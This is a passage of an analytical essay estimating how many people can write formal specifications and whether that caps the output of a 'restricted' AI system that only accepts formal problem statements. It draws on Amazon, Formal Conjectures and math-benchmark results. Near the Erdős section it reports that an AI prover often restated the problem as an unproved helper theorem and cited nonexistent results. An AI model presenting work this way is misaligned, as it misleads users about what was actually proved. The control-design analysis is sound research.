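Amazon probably has the largest concentration of specialists. AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018) puts Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group at 20 or more members after four years of hiring. Automated reasoning uses software to search for logical proofs, for instance that no outsider can reach a customer's stored files. During the coronavirus pandemic, the group's founder, Byron Cook, spoke in Amazon Science's *How AWS's Automated Reasoning Group helps make AWS and other Amazon products* of seven teams and perhaps 50 doctoral interns in a single year. He estimates in a Fast Company profile, republished as Kognitos' *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*, that he has gathered the largest group of automated reasoning experts in the technology industry.

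Amazon does not seem to publish the current size of that group. *A decade of mathematical certainty*, a 2026 Amazon Science retrospective, describes teams working on hardware, security and translating ordinary language into logic, but gives no total. A company that takes on 50 doctoral interns in a year needs a good number of permanent staff to supervise them, so the group probably numbers in the low hundreds.

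Only some of those people spend their time writing specifications. Much of the group's effort has gone into tools that spare others from writing them. For example, a customer who wants to know whether strangers can read her files gives Amazon's tool the access rules she has already written. The tool translates the rules into logic and finds every way they allow someone to gain access. Millions of customers benefit from formal reasoning this way, though hardly any of them could write a formula. The specialists who make the underlying search faster also do valuable work, but in a restricted system they would work on the solver rather than the specifications.

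A head count of Amazon's specialists would also miss engineers in other departments who write TLA+ when designing a service. These engineers could not easily get jobs in the specialist group, where Amazon has advertised a position requiring either a doctorate or a master's degree with at least four years of experience in theorem proving or automated reasoning. A few weeks of writing TLA+ would fall well short of that, even if the specification had caught a serious design error.

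A demanding project can use many specialists. In *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Cook puts the ratio at roughly one formal methods expert for each engineer on Amazon's new hypervisor, the program that keeps customers apart when they share a machine. If every important system needed that many, a few thousand experts could support only a few thousand engineers. But the hypervisor team had to find the proofs as well as specify what to prove, and a solver would take over finding the proofs.

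It would help less with agreeing on the specification, which Cook considers by far the hardest part. He remembers spending a lot of time on shuttle buses between office buildings, trying to get teams to agree on whether they had it right. One of his examples is the common rule that all data at rest must be encrypted. Somebody has to say which methods count as encryption, since a toy cipher presumably doesn't. Then somebody has to define "at rest". Data on a disk qualifies, but it is less clear whether data that circulates endlessly through a network and never reaches a disk does. Cook counts three or four refinements in talking through this very simple case.

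He says the traditional arrangement pairs a formal methods specialist with an expert in the subject, who might know about aircraft, railway signals or biology. The two build a formal version, try examples, find out what they misunderstood and start again. This helps the supply of specifications, because no single person has to know both railway signalling and Rocq. The formal methods specialist will usually be the harder of the two to find.

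Galois, the company whose clients couldn't say what they wanted, is much smaller. Its slides for a 2024 meeting (Kiniry, 2024) give "120+" employees, and Built In's *Galois*, an undated company profile, gives 157. Both figures include people who work on machine learning, data science and user interface design, so perhaps half the staff, some 60 to 80 people, could write a specification for a new system.

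Several newer companies build AI on top of Lean. Lean FRO's history of the language lists Harmonic, which it calls the first startup based on Lean and dates to 2024, along with Axiom, Pramaana Labs and Math, Inc. Pramaana Labs announced $27 million in funding in June 2026. I have found no reliable staff figures for these companies. They probably add less to the total than their funding suggests, because many of their employees will be machine learning engineers, and the Lean experts they hire are likely to be Mathlib contributors already. Lean FRO also recruits many of its staff from the community. Hiring such a person may increase the time she spends writing Lean, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can write it.

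### Two guesses about the whole field

Two well-informed people have guessed the world total, and their guesses differ by about a factor of ten. Kleppmann estimated "maybe a few hundred people" and called this a wild guess. Cook put the number of automated reasoning practitioners at about 3,000, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Can "Automated Reasoning" Reduce, If Not Stop, AI Hallucinations?* (2025).

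Most of the difference comes from what each of them was counting. Kleppmann meant people who can write proofs like the one for seL4, which is the solver's job in a restricted system. The figure of "a few hundred" may well be about right for people who could lead a project on the scale of seL4, but it is too low for everyone who can prove a theorem in a proof assistant. Mathlib alone has had 770 contributors, and about 250 people with over two years of Rocq experience filled in a long questionnaire.

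Cook's figure of 3,000 is closer to what we need, but it presumably includes people who design search methods and have never had to specify anybody's product. It probably leaves out most pure mathematicians who write Lean, and the engineers who use TLA+ a few times a year. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that Amazon has hired most of the field's experts over the past decade, including 97 interns. Most of 3,000 would be more than 1,500 people. Either "experts" means a far smaller group than "practitioners", or one of the two statements is imprecise.

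Surveys of formal methods users in general don't show how many people can write formal specifications. The largest study of its kind, when it appeared, had 216 respondents, who reported that a lack of skills and education was among the main obstacles to wider use. That is consistent with a shortage but doesn't measure its size.

### Adding up the groups

The people who matter most for a restricted system are those who can specify a protocol, component or mathematical theory for which no suitable definitions exist. I include people who would need a partner who knows the subject, as in the pairs that Cook describes.

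For Lean, I estimate this group at 300 to 800 people. For the lower figure, I assume that about a third of Mathlib's authors are still active, as the overlap between Firsching's two lists suggests, and add a few people from outside the library. For the higher figure, I assume that capable people who never contributed to Mathlib roughly offset contributors who only tidied proofs. The Rocq survey gives 500 to 1,250, and my guess for TLA+ was 200 to 1,500. Isabelle, Agda and similar proof assistants might add another 200 to 800, since people who specify well in one of these languages could learn another without starting again.

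Those figures add up to between 1,200 and 4,350, but some people are counted more than once. Many respondents to the Rocq survey also had experience with other proof assistants, most often Agda, and the organisers had advertised on the Lean and Agda forums. Subtracting about an eighth for overlap leaves roughly 1,000 to 4,000. A convenient single figure is 2,000, which is twice the low end and half the high end. Cook's figure of 3,000 also falls within the range, which supports it slightly, though he was counting a somewhat different population.

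Fewer people can audit other people's specifications. Mathlib has 60 reviewers, Wayne's bus holds 70 or 80 people, and about 155 recent Rocq users reported more than five years of practice. That makes nearly 300 people, probably with little overlap. Some of the Rocq veterans may be poor judges of a specification outside their specialty, but other veterans didn't answer the survey, and companies employ experts who are unknown outside them. I doubt the total is above 1,000.

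These figures count people, not full-time workers, so a professor who reviews Lean on Friday afternoons counts the same as a consultant who writes TLA+ all week. Members of the same group are also not interchangeable. A number theorist from Mathlib would be of little immediate use to a team specifying a database, and the Rocq users who verify software would struggle with a conjecture in algebraic geometry. The number of people suited to any particular kind of request may be in the dozens.

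These counts leave out chip engineers who write formal properties for a living, in languages made for hardware. Nearly all chip makers have used automated reasoning to check their designs since a flaw in Intel's Pentium chips cost the company half a billion dollars in 1994, according to the profile on Kognitos' site. The engineers who write these properties may well outnumber everyone who can specify a new system in Lean, Rocq or TLA+. A restricted system that accepted their languages would have many more potential users, at least for questions about circuits.

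The groups in the table are nested, so each row includes everyone in the rows beneath it. The ranges are for late 2026.

| Group | Number of people | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Has tried Lean, Rocq, TLA+ or a similar tool | 50,000–200,000 | Lean's editor extension had passed 100,000 installations by September 2025. The low end assumes two installations per person; the high end allows for growth since then and for students who met other tools in class. |
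| Can write a simple statement correctly, using existing definitions | 3,000–15,000 | The low end takes a fifth of Lean's 10,000 forum members in 2024, about 1,000 Rocq users and several hundred others. The high end takes half of a forum that has kept growing, 3,900 Rocq users and a few thousand people who use TLA+ or other tools, many of them inside companies. Both allow for overlap. |
| Can specify a new system or theory, with help on the subject if necessary | 1,000–4,000 | The sum of the estimates for Lean, Rocq, TLA+ and similar languages, less about an eighth for people who use more than one. Unpublished work in companies accounts for much of the width. |
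| Can audit specifications that other people wrote | 300–1,000 | Mathlib's reviewers, Wayne's busload and the long-standing Rocq users come to nearly 300. The high end allows for experts who decline to review, ignored the survey or work out of public view. |

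## The argument that experts cap a restricted system's output

In Arbital's dialogue about a theorem-proving machine, Bob complained that most of the work in his field is thinking up the theorems. An argument with four premises turns his complaint into a claim about numbers:

1. Every task reaches the restricted system as a formal specification.
2. Only specification-literate people can write a formal specification.
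3. Each specification takes hours of their time that nobody can skip.
4. The solver answers specifications faster than these people write them.

If all four premises are true, the system's useful output cannot exceed the posing rate, which is the number of correct formal problem statements that reach the solver in a given time. More computers or a better solver would not raise that limit. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them or argue that the number of problems is the wrong thing to count.

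### The posing rate

The posing rate for a year is:

```
posing rate = N × f × H × r / c
```

N is the number of people who can write formal specifications, f is the share of their working time they spend writing them for the system, and H is the number of hours in a working year. Multiplying these gives the hours available each year. Dividing by c, the hours it takes to write one statement and have a colleague review it, gives the number of statements. Multiplying by r, the share of statements that are right, excludes the misformalisations.

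In a year, the solver cannot answer more problems than experts pose or more than its capacity allows. It may well answer fewer, since some correctly stated problems will be too hard for it.

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose 1,000 people each spend a quarter of a 1,600-hour year on specifications, for a total of 400,000 hours. (The year is shorter than the 1,800 hours used earlier, to allow for illness and meetings.) If each statement takes 8 hours, they write 50,000 a year, and if 80% are right, the solver receives 40,000 correct problems. If each statement takes 80 hours, the working value for a new design model of a real protocol, the solver receives 4,000 correct problems a year at the same 80% rate.

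If the developers ran 1,000 copies of the solver day and night, and each copy answered one problem an hour, the copies could answer 8.76 million problems a year. The 40,000 correct problems would use less than 0.5% of that capacity, and the 4,000 would use less than 0.05%. Each of the thousand writers would have to finish a statement about every three minutes to keep every copy busy.

Doubling N, f, H or r doubles the posing rate, and so does halving c. The inputs differ greatly, though, in how far they could plausibly move:

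| Input | Illustrative value | Plausible range | Highest posing rate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, people who can specify something new | 1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4 |
| f, share of their time | 0.25 | 0.1–1 | 10 |
| H, hours in a working year | 1,600 | 1,400–2,000 | 1.4 |
| r, share of statements that are right | 0.8 | 0.5–0.95 | 1.9 |
| c, hours per statement | 8 or 80 | 40 minutes to 1,800 hours | 2,700 |

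The range for r comes from two collections of Lean problems. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have corrected about 4% of their statements so far, while reviewers of *MiniF2F* found mismatches in more than half. The range for f runs from a professor who writes Lean on an occasional afternoon to a full-time consultant. An employer can change f fairly quickly by paying people to do more of this work.

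Hours per statement (c) could change the result by a factor of about 2,700, compared with about 110 for the other four inputs combined. An estimate of the posing rate therefore depends mainly on what kind of problem people bring, and much less on whether the world has 1,000 experts or 4,000.

N also depends on c, which the formula does not show, because more people can write an easy statement than a hard one. Somewhere between 3,000 and 15,000 people can state a simple problem using existing definitions. At 40 minutes each, with the other inputs unchanged, they would pose between 1.4 million and 7.2 million correct problems a year. The higher figure is more than 80% of the imaginary solver's capacity, so the cap nearly disappears for simple problems. If instead every request needed an 1,800-hour model of an existing system, the thousand experts would pose fewer than 180 a year.

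Maximising the posing rate would be a mistake in any case, because wrong statements can do harm. The formula counts them only as wasted time, but the bank that received a valid proof of a worthless overdraft guarantee would be worse off than if it had asked for nothing. Suppose the writers spend 10 hours on each statement instead of 8, and the extra care raises the share that are right from 80% to 95%. They now produce 38,000 correct statements a year instead of 40,000, but only 2,000 wrong ones instead of 10,000.

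### How much a faster solver helps

There is also a limit to how much the wait for a single answer can be shortened, and the reasoning comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) was replying to people who wanted to make computers faster by connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions in the programs of the time did housekeeping, such as managing data, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the speed to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

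Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes out the formula that later readers drew from it. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with those above, it is:

```
speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)
```

Here s is the share of the original time that stays the same, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes.

Suppose an engineer needs 8 hours to write a specification and the solver needs 100 hours to meet it. A solver 1,000 times faster would need only 0.1 hours, cutting the total from 108 hours to 8.1 and making the whole process about 13 times faster. Even an instantaneous solver would make it only 13.5 times faster. With the 0.1-hour solver, halving the writing time would nearly double the speed again. If the specification instead took 80 hours to write, the same improvement in the solver would make the process only a little over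 twice as fast.

Amdahl's law applies to the time from starting a request to getting the answer, while the posing rate limits the number of answers in a year. The two can differ because the engineer can start her next specification while the solver works on the previous one. Writing full time, 1,600 hours a year, she would finish 200 specifications at 8 hours each. At 100 hours per problem, the old solver would need 20,000 hours, which three copies running all year could supply.

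The fourth premise is therefore easier to satisfy than it looks. A solver can be much slower than the engineer on each problem and still keep up with her if the developers can afford to run a few copies. They can rent more computers within a day, but can't hire another person who knows both Rocq and railway signalling that quickly.

### Harder problems instead of more problems

Gustafson thought Amdahl's law rested on an unrealistic assumption. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, had run three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in these programs had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200. The researchers reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

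They got these results by making the problems larger. Amdahl's formula applies to a problem of fixed size, but people with a more powerful computer usually choose a finer grid or simulate more steps. The sequential work, such as loading the program, hardly grows when they do. Gustafson concluded that it is often more realistic to fix the running time and ask how much larger a problem the machine can handle in that time.

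People with a more powerful solver could likewise ask harder questions, and a harder question need not take longer to write. The Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, is an extreme case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof as a Lean library with 17 million lines of code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Nobody had to write a new specification, despite the size of the proof.

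A single statement can therefore keep a solver busy for as long as its owners are willing to pay. The 0.5% figure in the worked example depends on each answer taking an hour. If the experts submit 50,000 statements a year, right and wrong, the thousand copies could spend about a week on each. If typical requests needed longer than that, the fourth premise would fail and the solver would become the tighter limit. At present, practitioners mostly report that specification is the tighter limit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that verifies software, find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling as proofs have become cheaper.

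The Riemann hypothesis also shows why a count of problems is a poor measure of usefulness, since it counts the same as a beginner's programming exercise. If a few problems account for most of the value, a system limited to 4,000 requests a year could deliver nearly everything that people want from it. Hubinger's examples of protein folding and nanotechnology support the same conclusion.

The pool of experts is also large compared with some very ambitious projects. The opinion article in Communications of the ACM estimated that eight to ten big specifications for the world's core software would take 100 to 120 person-years. A thousand experts working a quarter of their time supply about 250 person-years every year. They could in theory write the whole set in less than half a year, but it would take longer because a hundred people can't usefully write one specification together, and many of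 the thousand would know nothing about processors or databases.

This objection is consistent with all four premises but makes their conclusion less alarming. Its weakness is that someone has to know which problems are valuable. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis is important, and it already has a precise statement. Engineers and doctors have no comparable list of agreed problems. Their most valuable problems may also be among the hardest to specify, since a useful specification for a drug would need formal definitions of a good deal of biology. People often find out which questions are important by trying many of them, and a low posing rate would make that hard.

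### Requests that software writes

The first premise is true by definition if the interface accepts only formal specifications. Developers could make it false by accepting requests in ordinary language, but they would lose the protection they chose the interface for.

The premise leaves open who or what writes the specifications, and the solver itself may write many of them. To prove a hard theorem, it will usually state and prove smaller ones, and a 17-million-line proof must contain a vast number of these. No user has to ask for these intermediate results, so the posing rate limits only outside requests.

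Software outside the system can also write requests, as it does at Amazon's cloud business. *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* (Whalen, 2023) reports that Amazon uses automated solvers more than a billion times a day. These programs decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Some queries check customers' security settings in real time, and others are large questions about code and hardware that are difficult for even the best solvers available. More recently, Amazon has reported about one billion daily calls to a single solver, cvc5. At that rate, cvc5 handles 40,000 calls, a year of correct requests in the worked example, in about three and a half seconds.

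Zelkova, Amazon's tool for translating customers' access rules into logic, produces some of these queries. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes Zelkova's formal definition of "public". Among other conditions, a rule counts as public if it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses.

Somebody had to decide that "public" depends partly on the number of addresses, choose the threshold and express the definition in logic. This is the same kind of work as deciding what "data at rest" means. Once experts had written the definition, software could apply it to any customer's rules without further expert time.

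The figure of a billion calls should be read with care, because one question from a customer may produce several calls, and a call that returns while she waits is a much smaller task than writing a new compiler. Some of the calls would also fit poorly with a strictly restricted system. For example, Amazon sometimes uses cvc5 to check text in ordinary language against an organisation's policies, which requires something outside the solver to interpret the text. Checking access rules fits better, because the translating software is fixed in advance and sends only what its formulas can hold, although the rules still contain some information about the organisation that wrote them.

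Ordinary programming tests can also serve as requests. A fuzz test feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Programmers write such tests in everyday programming languages and need no knowledge of logic. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which its model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. The property to be proved for each program was that it would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

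*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs for 239 test programs, averaging about 750,000 lines each. The 239 statements have the same form and differ only in the program they refer to. They also share a formal model of the processor and operating system, and most of the difficulty of specifying them is in writing that model. Adding another test program should therefore take little extra specification work, though it may require another very long proof.

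The second premise is therefore false as worded. Customers who have never studied logic cause software to write formal queries all day, and programmers' tests can become theorems. But someone with specialist knowledge still has to define each kind of question first, and in neither example can a person ask for anything outside the kinds already defined. The no-crash theorem would hold even for an image library that turned every photograph upside down. A programmer who cared about that would need a different specification, which would probably take much longer to write.

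### How reuse saves hours

Reuse also weakens the third premise. Suppose experts spend T hours on a template, which is a specification with blanks for the details, and each user then needs e hours to fill in the blanks. If m people use it, the average time per request is:

```
c = T / m + e
```

If a template takes 80 hours to write and serves 1,000 requests, each of which takes 10 minutes to fill in, the average falls to about 15 minutes per request, only 5 of which are expert time. If software fills in the blanks, as it does for Amazon's customers, e is practically zero and the average keeps falling as more people use the template.

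Sometimes people can reuse a specification unchanged. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Byron Cook describes how Amazon replaced its authorization engine, the program that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud. Engineers wrote a formal specification of what the old engine did, then built a new engine that provably does the same. They then made the new engine faster, for example by improving how it compares text and removing repeated calculations, and reran the proofs after every change. The new engine is now 50% faster than the old one.

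In a restricted system, each of those improvements could be a separate request for a faster program that meets the same specification. The solver might work on these requests for years, and the experts would only have to return to the specification when the engine's job changed. Writing the initial specification probably took a lot of work, because it had to match an engine that had evolved over 15 years.

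The best evidence that templates could cover much of what people ask comes from a 1999 paper, *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, in which Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett looked at properties that engineers check with model checkers and similar tools. One of their examples is that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between the time someone calls it there and the time it opens its doors there. In one widely used logic, that sentence becomes a formula with five nested "until" clauses. With their system, an engineer instead chooses a pattern ("this happens at most so many times") and a scope ("between these two events"), copies the ready-made formula and puts in her own conditions.

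Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including work on aircraft electronics, databases and communication protocols. They found that 511 of them, or 92%, fitted one of their patterns. Three simple patterns accounted for 80% of the collection: something is always true, something never happens, or one event always leads to another.

There are reasons to discount the 92% a little. More than half of the specifications came from the researchers, their collaborators or their students, though the most common patterns ranked in the same order among the 251 from other people. About ten specifications were clearly wrong, and the researchers counted these as matches when they could tell what the author had meant. They believed, mainly from teaching experience, that patterns help people write specifications faster or more accurately, but acknowledged that they had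 not tested this.

Such patterns reduce the time an engineer spends writing a formula, but they don't remove most of the time she spends deciding what to require. In the spinlock example, `MutualExclusion` fits the pattern for something that is always true, and `SomeoneEnters` fits the pattern for one event leading to another, so an engineer with the catalogue could have written both formulas in a few minutes. But she would still have had to work out for herself that she needed the second formula and a fairness condition.

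For that reason, the third premise holds up better for large, unfamiliar requests than for small ones. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) also supports the premise. It describes a method in which AI models take a formal specification in Rocq and produce both the program and the proof, much as a restricted system's solver would. Writing the specification still takes substantial expert effort for systems spread over many machines, and the paper calls it the largest open problem. AI models could save some of that effort by drafting specifications, but *AuXSpec* (2026) warns that automated methods may produce incorrect ones.

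### New kinds of problem and new instances of old ones

Even when specifications can be reused, expert time limits how many new kinds of problem people can add each year. Experts have to specify each new kind once, but further instances of it may take them almost no time. If c is the number of hours needed to specify a new kind, the formula gives the yearly limit, which is 4,000 kinds with the illustrative inputs and c set to 80. If users then ask 1,000 questions of each kind, the solver receives 4 million problems, nearly half of what its thousand copies can answer. After a second year, with 8,000 kinds in use, users could fill almost the whole capacity.

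At Amazon, a shortage of experts limited the number of teams that could start using formal methods, but it didn't stop established tools from answering more questions. FM@Scale's *Formal Methods at Scale* (2019), the organisers' notes on a talk by Cook, records that Amazon had too few experts in automated reasoning to extend the work to many more teams. Tools such as Coq were so hard to learn that mainly insiders with doctorates used them. Less than four years later, Whalen reported a billion uses of automated solvers a day. The comparison with restricted AI isn't perfect, because the experts in 2019 had to find proofs as well as write specifications.

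The person asking can't always tell a new kind of problem from an old one. Checking whether another customer's files are public is an old kind for Amazon. Checking whether her rules comply with a privacy law would be a new kind, though it may sound like a small extension and the access rules could be exactly the same. An expert would first have to define terms such as consent and legitimate purpose, probably with a lawyer's help, and might find that the law doesn't settle every case.

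The cap is also much tighter within a single field than for the world as a whole, because experts can't easily move between fields. If 30 people can specify new railway signalling problems, and the other inputs stay the same, including 80 hours per problem, they can add about 120 new kinds of problem a year. Railway companies that wanted more would have to wait, even if the solver were idle and hundreds of number theorists were free.

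## Whether stating problems or solving them is the tighter limit

A shortage of experts who can write formal specifications can limit a restricted system's output only if the system solves problems faster than people can state them. Several AI systems already work from formal statements, mostly in mathematics, and their results give some idea of when this happens.

### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two AI systems on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. One system, AlphaProof, searches for proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that people translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems started, and Scientific American reports that DeepMind's own team did the translation. The systems took up to three days on some problems but solved one within minutes. That was probably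 the geometry problem, which the other system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including one that only five human contestants solved.

The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. When Wieser (2024) announced the result on the Lean chat forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard jokingly asked whether a system that needs three days for a problem can claim a silver medal.

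The translators probably needed far less than three days to state the six olympiad problems. PutnamBench reports that writing and checking a similar statement took about 35 minutes, and at that rate all six would take three and a half hours. Stating the geometry problem therefore almost certainly took longer than solving it, but AlphaProof spent more than a hundred times as long on its slowest problem as a person would have needed to state it.

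By 2026, AI solved competition problems so routinely that the tighter limit was clearly the supply of people who could state them formally. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program in which an AI model edits a Lean file, reads the checker's error messages and keeps revising until the proof passes or the money runs out. The program solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, using Lean statements from the company Axiom, and 670 of the 672 problems now in PutnamBench. With a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 598 of the 672 at an average cost of about $1.08 per problem, counting the failures. One specialist writing such statements full time would produce about 2,700 a year, and the cheap model could attempt them all for less than $3,000.

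### Nine Erdős problems out of 353

The results look very different for unsolved problems. Many of those best known to AI developers come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of short questions, mostly about numbers and networks of points. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps an online catalogue of more than 1,200 problems by Erdős and his collaborators.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on some of them. A user gives this system a Lean file containing a theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Copies of the language model Gemini then rewrite the file, guided by Lean's error messages, and can use AlphaProof to fill gaps. Other copies rank the partial proofs so the system can build on the most promising ones.

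The researchers ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements then in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, stopping each search after 3,000 rounds if it had found no proof. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

They also tried 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and the system proved 44, or 9%. These were much cheaper. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that, according to the developers, a solved conjecture cost them roughly $10 on average and about $50 for the hardest few.

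In both trials, there were far more statements than solutions. More Lean experts would not have helped with the other 344 Erdős problems, because their formal statements already existed. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and found that the system often moved the whole difficulty into a helper theorem that restated the problem in slightly different words, then left that theorem unproved. In several other attempts, it relied on published results that do not exist. Better-written statements would not have prevented these mathematical failures.

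With another 353 problems of similar difficulty, the system would probably have solved about nine more, for roughly twice the total cost. Somebody who wants as many new theorems as possible, and doesn't mind which, could therefore still use more statements. But the backlog shows that the solver had not caught up with the people writing statements, and the cap argument depends on that.

### Where the statements came from

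Tsoukalas and colleagues could try 353 Erdős problems at once because other people had spent months writing formal statements of them. DeepMind released *Formal Conjectures* as an open-source project in May 2025. According to the project's description in the Lean package index, formal libraries held a growing number of theorems with proofs but lacked open conjectures with only the statement formalised.

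DeepMind's researchers and outside contributors wrote the early statements in *Formal Conjectures* entirely by hand. Most recent submissions use AI tools, though people still review each one. The first tagged release had 2,615 statements, including 1,029 open problems. By autumn 2026, the collection had 1,642 open problems.

Contributors seldom had to invent the problems. Half of the open statements, 827, come from Bloom's catalogue, another 286 from conjectures listed on Wikipedia, and 98 from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Mathematicians had spent decades choosing and wording these questions, so contributors only had to translate them into Lean. A new field without such lists would accumulate formal statements more slowly, even with the same number of Lean experts.

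The OEIS statements took much less human work. DeepMind's team began with 2,649 open conjectures and had Gemini select 500 that looked interesting, were not famous and seemed suitable for automatic proof. Gemini also wrote the Lean versions, and the team dropped eight for technical reasons. To guard against mistranslation, the team required the solver to prove first that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence.

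People then reviewed only the 44 of 492 conjectures that the system had proved. Reviewing statements after the solver has run saves expert time when the solver fails often, since a mistake in an unsolved statement does little harm. It would save much less if the solver succeeded nine times in ten.

### What later systems solved

The OEIS conjectures provide the cleanest comparison over time, because later systems attempted the same Lean statements. Adamczewski, at the research group Epoch AI, gave general-purpose models a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, although Anthropic released it only about three months after the Gemini model that AlphaProof Nexus used. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of a random 100 of the 492, with the limit raised to $200.

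The 147 solutions cost about $10 each, but nobody could know in advance which attempts would succeed. If every failure used its full $50, the cost including failures was closer to $130 per solution. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share solved by about ten percentage points. If that trend continued, going from 44% to 64% would take a budget of $20,000 per problem.

These conjectures are probably easier than most open problems, since some had probably never been seriously attempted. For nearly half of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the set.

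Solvers have made less progress on problems that mathematicians have worked on. Moalla and colleagues ran their program on 236 open targets from *Formal Conjectures*, and it settled eight, or 3.4%. One was a variant of an Erdős problem about colouring whole numbers, and another was about whether a certain highly entangled quantum state exists.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a harder test, using 68 problems that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty from the 652 in his catalogue still open in August 2026. Each of five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution.

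People and AI systems without those limits did much better. By October 29, they had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. That count includes solutions found with or without AI, with no limit on money or expert guidance, so it shows how fast mathematicians are now solving a list of hard problems rather than what a solver can do alone.

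OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 also look cheap by comparison. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation in total, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But that figure covers only problems the model solved. The model also turned its arguments into Lean only after finding them, whereas a restricted system would need the problem stated in Lean before it could start.

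Progress has been faster on theorems with a known proof. Most problems in Lean Eval, a benchmark created in April 2026, require a formal proof of a hard theorem that mathematicians have already proved on paper. ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the leaderboard with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Math's Axiom Prover later led with 264. One of those was the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Once someone has defined such a set, the Lean statement fits on one line.

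The organiser of Lean Eval had to work to find statements that were hard enough. In Lean's introduction to the benchmark, he explains that he dropped any problem that an AI prover called Aristotle could solve in a single query. For theorems of ordinary difficulty, choosing problems was already a tighter limit than solving them.

### Whether the stock is running out

The supply of open statements is still growing. At the first tagged release, the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* set aside a random 100 of its 1,029 open statements as a fixed test. *Formal Conjectures* reports that they have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved, including three that already had an answer in the literature.

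If 17% of the original open statements have been reclassified, about 175 have left the open pool. The pool still grew by 613, so contributors must have added nearly 800, or between four and five for each one that left. Because the 17% comes from a sample of 100, the true ratio could be anywhere from three to seven. Even at the low end, contributors are adding open problems faster than anyone is solving them.

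Of the 2,923 statements that people have already settled, 1,689 also have no known formal proof. Some of these may lack one only because nobody has paid for an attempt, rather than because the solver can't prove them. On a sample of 100 statements with known answers, half of them research results and the rest mostly simple checks, the program built by Moalla and colleagues proved 78.

The stock could still shrink in a particular area. Erdős will pose no more problems, and the ones left in Bloom's catalogue will increasingly be those that both people and machines have tried and failed to solve. New conjectures will have to come from current research, and somebody must find them in papers and work out exactly what they mean. AI tools already do part of this work. If a restricted system could not use statements drafted by AI, its stock would probably grow more slowly than *Formal Conjectures*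 has.

### A rule for which limit binds

The number of answers depends on the posing rate and on how many of those problems the solver can solve:

```
answers per year = posing rate × p
```

Here p is the share of statements that the solver settles at a price its owners are willing to pay. A perfect solver would have a p of 1, so switching to one would multiply the number of answers by 1/p. The table shows how much this would help with different kinds of problem.

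| Problems | Solved | Share solved (p) | Answers from a perfect solver, relative to now (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University competition problems (PutnamBench) | 670 of 672 | 99.7% | 1.003 times |
| Mixed statements with known answers (*Formal Conjectures*) | 78 of 100 | 78% | 1.3 times |
| Little-studied conjectures about sequences (OEIS) | 147 of 492 | 30% | 3.3 times |
| Open targets (*Formal Conjectures*) | 8 of 236 | 3.4% | 30 times |
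| Difficult Erdős problems chosen by Bloom | 2 of 68 | 3% | 34 times |

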